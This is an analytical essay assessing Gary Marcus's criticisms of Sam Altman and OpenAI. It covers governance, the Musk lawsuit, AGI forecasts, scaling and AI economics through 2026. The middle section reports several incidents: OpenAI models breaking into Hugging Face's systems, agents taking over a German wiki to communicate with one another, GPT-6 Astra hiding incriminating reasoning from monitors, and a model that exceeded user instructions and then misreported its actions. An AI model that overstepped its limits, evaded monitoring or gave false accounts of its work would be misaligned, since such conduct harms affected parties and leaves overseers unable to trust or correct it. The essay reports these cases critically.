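By 2024 OpenAI wanted to change the structure that had allowed the board to fire Altman. In December it published a plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit would own shares and do charitable work but would no longer control the company. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than its founders had imagined, and that investors wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, could reduce its investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

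Former employees, charities and Musk objected. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. The two attorneys general approved a revised plan that October. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, with the right to more if the company's value rises steeply. Microsoft got about 27%, and employees and other investors got the remaining 47%. Altman got no shares, which makes it harder to argue that he wanted the restructuring for the money.

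The attorneys general attached conditions to the restructuring. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the committee's chairman may not sit on the company's board.

In his December 2023 defence of the board, Marcus objected to OpenAI's commercial turn. He pointed out that OpenAI had told the State of California that it would work for humanity as a whole and openly share its plans. He wrote that it had strayed "very far" from that mission, and that this was "primarily on Sam". The 2024 plan fits his account, since it would have ended the non-profit's control. The settlement fits it less well, because public officials made OpenAI keep that control, and the safety committee's powers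 are now part of an agreement with them.

Even so, the settlement does little about the problem Marcus identified in November 2023. The old board also had a clear legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but it lost because the staff were ready to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. The settlement wouldn't prevent that from happening again. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they have to supervise themselves. Tech Brew, summarising the New Yorker, reports that Altman's allies have filled the board. It also reports that an investor's terms weakened an earlier safety promise. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, any rival that comes closer to building AGI safely. According to Tech Brew, Amodei made this his main safety demand during the 2019 deal with Microsoft, then found out as the deal closed that Microsoft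 could veto any such merger.

Musk asked a court to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. He had given it $38 million in its first years, and he accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of secretly turning it into a money-making business. After a three-week trial in Oakland, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026 (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

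The verdict therefore neither clears Altman nor proves anything against him, but the testimony is more useful. Murati said that Altman would tell "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether business associates had repeatedly called him deceptive and a liar, he answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Murati also runs a competing company now, but her description matches the memo that Sutskever wrote with her help when both still worked for Altman.

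The most damaging document came from Brockman's private journal. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, he wrote in November 2017 that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to the non-profit if it became a benefit corporation a few months later. The entry shows that one of the founders saw a problem of honesty long before the public did, but it does not show what Altman thought. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit arm in 2017, on the condition that he controlled it, and had left when the others refused. If they are right, Musk is a poor champion of the non-profit, but that would not excuse OpenAI from its promises to the public.

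### "Pause OpenAI, now"

On 4 September 2026 Marcus called on the government to step in. Marcus (2026), in *Pause OpenAI, now*, insisted that he was not afraid of imminent AGI. He also repeated that an incident in July, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, was less alarming than it seemed, because it had happened in a test with some safeguards switched off. What frightened him was OpenAI's judgement. He gave four reasons:

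- Altman could not be trusted.
- OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor.
- A prominent former employee, Joshua Achiam, had published an essay that Marcus read as asking people to accept that rogue AI is here to stay.
- OpenAI had reportedly kept another incident quiet for weeks.

Achiam no longer worked at OpenAI, so his essay is weak evidence of the company's policy. Marcus treats him as one of its "proxies", partly because Achiam presumably still owns shares, but Marcus offers no evidence that anyone at OpenAI asked for the essay.

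The complaint about monitoring is well founded. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this "chain of thought" can let people notice when a model is planning something it should not do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. In some tests it escaped detection by OpenAI's monitors.

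OpenAI replied that these results came largely from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade monitoring. It reported that Astra behaved better than Sol overall, with about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI had also delayed the release to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and it extended its monitoring to all outside uses in which the model operates software tools.

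Both sides can be right, because a model may misbehave less often and still be harder to catch when it does. But lower monitorability also makes OpenAI's reassuring figures less certain, since a low count of warnings is weaker evidence if the model is better at hiding misbehavior. Marcus can fairly use the bad result to question OpenAI's caution, but it does not support his charge that the company is dishonest, because OpenAI published it itself on the day of the release.

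For that he relied on the other incident. On the morning of his essay, Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reported that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a website and used it to communicate with one another. OpenAI confirmed this only after the report appeared. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that unnamed employees told Reuters that staff had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but it did not address the claim about executives or say when it had learned of the incident.

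OpenAI said it had seen the episode as another case of a model failing to follow human intentions, like those it had already made public, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. It promised to publish one within weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* finds some merit in this explanation. OpenAI has signed a European code with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the incident did not fit neatly into either category. American law did not require disclosure. The European Commission said it had received a report from OpenAI about the website but did not say when. In July, OpenAI had announced its part in the far more serious Hugging Face break-in, and Altman himself wrote of "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked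 startup*).

The missing standard is a weaker excuse because lawmakers asked OpenAI for information. After the July incident, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI asking whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. OpenAI had also invited researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face incident, but it limited them to roughly one week of events. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal, who had chaired the 2023 hearing, asked Altman when the company had learned about the website and why it had restricted the review. Blumenthal (2026) also asked when OpenAI had informed its safety committee and whether the company had ever rejected the committee's advice.

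Later that month, on 28 September, OpenAI said that it was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns. Marcus had accused the company of being unwilling to do this. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Tests had found that it could go beyond a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) calls it a cancellation.

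The announcement came a day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump, when OpenAI badly needed to look responsible. Public pressure may have influenced the decision. Still, holding back a finished model costs a company money and gives its rivals an opportunity, so the decision is better evidence of caution than anything Altman said that month.

Marcus's reading of the company's motives is weakly supported. In his essay he said that OpenAI's managers were willing to trade safety for "relatively modest gains in performance". On 16 September he added, in *Sam Altman says trust me* (Marcus, 2026), that OpenAI was burning cash and would compromise safety "for press and market share". OpenAI did need money, and it did release a model that it knew to be harder to monitor. But Marcus inferred that the need for money drove the release, and he produced no document or witness to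 support this. He also interpreted a long pause in a televised answer by Altman as an attempt to invent an ending to the sentence, though a pause does not show what Altman was thinking.

Marcus suggested a drastic remedy, a form of receivership in which an outsider runs a troubled company until it has fixed its main problems. He said he would not trust OpenAI until it had replaced both Altman and Brockman. His final request was milder than his title, asking Congress to investigate whether OpenAI should face sanctions or a pause. An investigation would be easier to justify on the evidence, because OpenAI still held the most important facts, such as who knew about the website and when. Pausing only OpenAI would also let its competitors carry on, and Marcus himself called the problem "systemic". He put the chance of a major cyber incident attributable to OpenAI within the next twelve months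 at "certainly over 50%", though he did not define "major".

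## Who has been closer to the truth about scaling and AGI?

In the essay that called for a pause, Marcus also stood by his view that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was probably not AGI. His dispute with Altman over how soon AGI will come and whether scaling can produce it is older than their dispute over Altman's honesty. Neither man has been right in all his forecasts about the pace of progress, the value of scaling, the reliability of the models and the companies' profits.

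### What they forecast

At the Cambridge Union in November 2023, Altman said that AGI would need another breakthrough. He did not think language models alone would produce a system that could "discover new physics". Marcus reprinted the remark and called it the sweetest vindication of all. But Altman had also said that scaling still worked and that OpenAI could push language models a good deal further, which he compared to climbing a hill whose peak was "still pretty far away".

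Altman then grew more confident. In September 2024, he wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, might arrive in "a few thousand days", though it could take longer. In January 2025, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood the term. That June, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. None of these statements gives a firm date, and a few thousand days from September 2024 runs to 2030 at the earliest, so nobody can yet say he was wrong.

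Marcus's 50-year guess to the Senate in May 2023 was just as loose, since he introduced it with "maybe let's say", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. By August 2025, in an essay about how disappointing progress had been, he was writing that AGI would come "Maybe in the next decade", a large cut in a little over two years.

His other predictions were more definite. From 2022 he said that hallucinations and unreliability would persist, and that large language models would not reach AGI without a new paradigm. In August 2023 he predicted that OpenAI would lose its lead and price wars would erode profits, because every company was using similar methods and data. In 2024 he offered to bet against Elon Musk's prediction that an AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025. Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor, Damion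 Hankejh, proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Musk's deadline passed without such a system.

### "A troll or just extremely intellectually dishonest"

Hours after Altman published "The Gentle Singularity", Marcus posted a picture of Altman's head on a portrait of Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company, Theranos, had deceived its investors. He wrote that Altman kept making bigger promises that were harder to fulfill, and asked whether Holmes had done the same. Altman answered that he couldn't tell whether Marcus was "a troll or just extremely intellectually dishonest". He pointed to hundreds of millions of happy users and said that ChatGPT was the fifth-biggest website in the world. Marcus replied that he would praise OpenAI if it weren't for the hype, "much of it fanned by you", according to Wilkins in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*.

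The comparison with Holmes was unfair, because Theranos sold blood tests that did not work, whereas anyone could try ChatGPT and see what it did. But Altman's reply missed Marcus's complaint. Marcus was questioning a forecast of superintelligence, not OpenAI's sales, and the number of people who use a chatbot is little evidence of whether that forecast is right.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman called it a "significant step along our path toward AGI" and compared it to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. Many users were unimpressed, and some asked OpenAI to bring back the old models.

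In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, an essay he later corrected, Marcus wrote that Altman had "wildly overpromised". He argued that GPT-5 was plainly not AGI and that, after three years of hype, Altman had been unable to deliver the product that mattered most to him. He also cited a new study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, which found that models did much better on coding benchmarks than in real programming work. From this he concluded that language models "won't lead the way" to AGI. He noted that some people were already wondering about a new "AI winter", a period when funding and interest decline.

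Independent measurements from that month support a milder verdict. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete, on half its attempts, software tasks that take people about two hours and 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and about five minutes for GPT-4. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easier for people than for machines, GPT-5 scored 9.9%, while Grok 4, from Musk's xAI, scored about 16%. GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4 and somewhat better than the models just before it. Marcus was right that it fell short of what Altman had led people to expect, but these results were not evidence of an approaching AI winter.

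Days after the launch, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". According to Marcus's *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*, Altman also acknowledged that AI might be in a bubble. Marcus called the remark about AGI sour grapes. Altman's point was reasonable, since there is no agreed test for AGI, but he had used the term to promote GPT-5 less than two weeks earlier.

### GPT-6 Astra

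OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman called it AGI. Part of the case rested on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, all of which people can solve. A system gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal of each game.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, reports two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test's games. This harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. With a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

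*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness for the higher figure. That is too harsh, because the same model played the games both times, and a person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would struggle too. Still, OpenAI's announcement included the 99.9% without making clear how much it depended on the set-up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in December with the more generous harness.

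In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus called the model "pretty impressive" and accepted the reports that it was a genuine advance. He was most pleased by ARC Prize's finding that, when playing games, Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. Marcus had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade, and he found it "extraordinarily" vindicating to see them in an OpenAI product.

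Marcus has earned some of this credit. Astra's success suggests that explicit symbols help a machine deal with unfamiliar situations, as he argued in 2022. But Astra wrote the symbols itself, and ARC Prize did not report any separate symbolic program inside it. If a neural network can learn to do this through training, the case for building symbols in by hand is weaker. Marcus complained that OpenAI had said little about how the system works, so he cannot be sure which of his ideas it confirms.

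He denied that the score was proof of AGI and expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives this some support. The model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, but only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary work on a computer. OpenAI's own definition of AGI requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company published no Astra result for GDPval, its test of professional tasks, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out. Brockman therefore claimed more than OpenAI had shown.

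### Hundreds of proofs, and then Riemann

The mathematics of that autumn was a harder test for Marcus. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the figures:

- The model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, and proved special cases of another 27%.
- OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6% of those it tried.
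- 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.
- Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.
- A typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they put very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out.

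Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, mostly attacked OpenAI for not describing the model's design, its training or the procedure that produced the proofs. He wrote that the model could be a legitimate step toward AGI, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with "no generality whatsoever" outside mathematics. He was right about the secrecy, since OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. His second possibility was less plausible, at least in its strong form. The results covered most broad areas of mathematics, and only 21% of them were counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through many cases.

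On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis with the company's models. The original hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof fills 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Aaronson, a computer scientist, had been asked at dinner the night before whether such a proof was still several years away. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematics library have since verified the proof.

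In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave reasons for not calling it AGI. Alpöge had guided the models for months. The models relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which people had spent years writing. A computer can check a proof in a way that it can't check a medical judgement or a business plan. Marcus had predicted in 2024 that methods built on checking would help mathematics more than other fields. He compared the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, a spectacular use of brute force that led to little else.

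The point about checking is strong. The Deep Blue comparison is weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general language model that also writes software and answers questions. Marcus's argument from Alpöge's guidance also settles little, because a system could match most people at most tasks and still need an expert's help with the hardest problem in mathematics.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, drew the opposite lesson. In a comment reprinted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. He and Marcus agree that testability matters but disagree about how much of the world's important work is testable. Programming is largely testable, and people build AI by programming,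 so AI could still progress a great deal within the limit Marcus describes.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus, whose critics often say he moves the goalposts, set the criteria in advance in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The bet, made on 30 December 2024, is on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

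They expected ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing a short biography without making anything up, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two need an expert: writing a sound legal brief, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who can't program. The last four would be hard even for the best people alive: writing a Pulitzer-quality book, writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, making a Nobel-quality discovery, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Brundage therefore needs AI to manage at least two of these four, even if it manages the other six. The book, the screenplay and the discovery must also involve little or no human help.

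In January 2025, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. On the day Astra was released, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks.

That statement came before the autumn's mathematics and may already be out of date. The proof task now looks within reach. After a clarification, an AI passes if it correctly translates 20 papers out of 20, all based on mathematics already in existing libraries. The autumn's Lean proofs do not meet that condition, because the models were mostly formalising their own work. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video-game task, though those games are abstract and turn-based. Under the terms, a task also counts as achieved if it is feasible at modest cost, even if nobody has built a system to do it. The judges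 have not ruled, and they have more than a year left.

### Did progress stall, and was scaling enough?

Progress did not stall. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked which curve best predicted data left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four, driven by "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

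In November 2026, OpenAI published newer figures on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They give the "loss" of 13 OpenAI models, a measure of how badly each model predicts text it has never seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the losses had been falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and have fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, around seven times as fast.

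Marcus was warning about diminishing returns during the slow years, so the data give him some support for that period. But *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then caught up all at once. If so, the slow years reflect one company's difficulties more than a limit of the method, and the recent rate may not last. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader measures of ability show no matching jump in 2026. METR suspects this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, but it presents this only as a hypothesis.

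Marcus has been closer to the truth about pure scaling. Some of the best evidence comes from Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 research on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that pretraining loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, with a loss of about 0.876 against 0.902. But it scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, while o3 scored 149, according to the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Reinforcement learning had improved overall ability more than better text prediction had.

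The gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 also counts against an argument that Marcus quoted with approval after GPT-5 came out. In the New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport had compared improvements made after pretraining to souping up a Toyota Camry, which will never make it a Ferrari. He wrote that these improvements did not seem to strengthen models as much as scaling once had.

Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth in ability in recent years. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, disclosed in a post covered by 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In small-scale experiments, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that improvements in data between 2019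 and 2025 made training 12 times as efficient, while improvements in the models themselves made it 3.7 times as efficient.

Marcus's narrow thesis, that making language models bigger would not be enough, has held up, and Altman said much the same in Cambridge. Marcus's wider thesis, that deep learning would need a different paradigm to get much further, has held up poorly. Reinforcement learning and better data are improvements within deep learning, and they still need enormous computing power. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Lean is the best example in Marcus's favour, since it is a symbolic system and the mathematical results depended on it to check them.

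### Reliability

Marcus has been closer to the truth on reliability. Astra failed more than a quarter of the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, by OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Even in mathematics, where errors are easiest to catch, some of the October proofs had to be taken down.

The models have still improved. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, down from about 75 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. Marcus sometimes uses weaker evidence. In November 2026 he wrote that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code had caused a large outage at Microsoft, but he gave no evidence that it had.

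### Does the business pay?

Marcus's forecast about competition has largely come true. Rival companies caught up with OpenAI, and cheap Chinese models that anyone can download forced prices down. According to Marcus (2026), in *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?*, OpenAI cut its revenue forecast by $20 billion in October 2026 and delayed its IPO until 2027. In May, people had been talking about a trillion-dollar valuation.

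A month later he thought the end might be near. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) writes that over six months shares had fallen 29% at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, and 54% at CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. He argued that OpenAI had never been demonstrably profitable, and that Anthropic had been for only one quarter, with help from subsidies. But he also blamed the fall in share prices on a scandal at Nvidia and the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, neither of which is evidence about the cost of running a language model.

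In the same essay, Marcus admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected" and that he could be wrong about the timing again. Anyone who had acted on his first warning in August 2023, when he asked whether generative AI would turn out to be a dud, would have missed three years of rising prices. By his own figures, Anthropic could still hope for a valuation of $1.5 trillion after the fall. Investors may yet lose a great deal of money, as Altman conceded when he spoke of a bubble, but hundreds of millions of people use the product they have funded.
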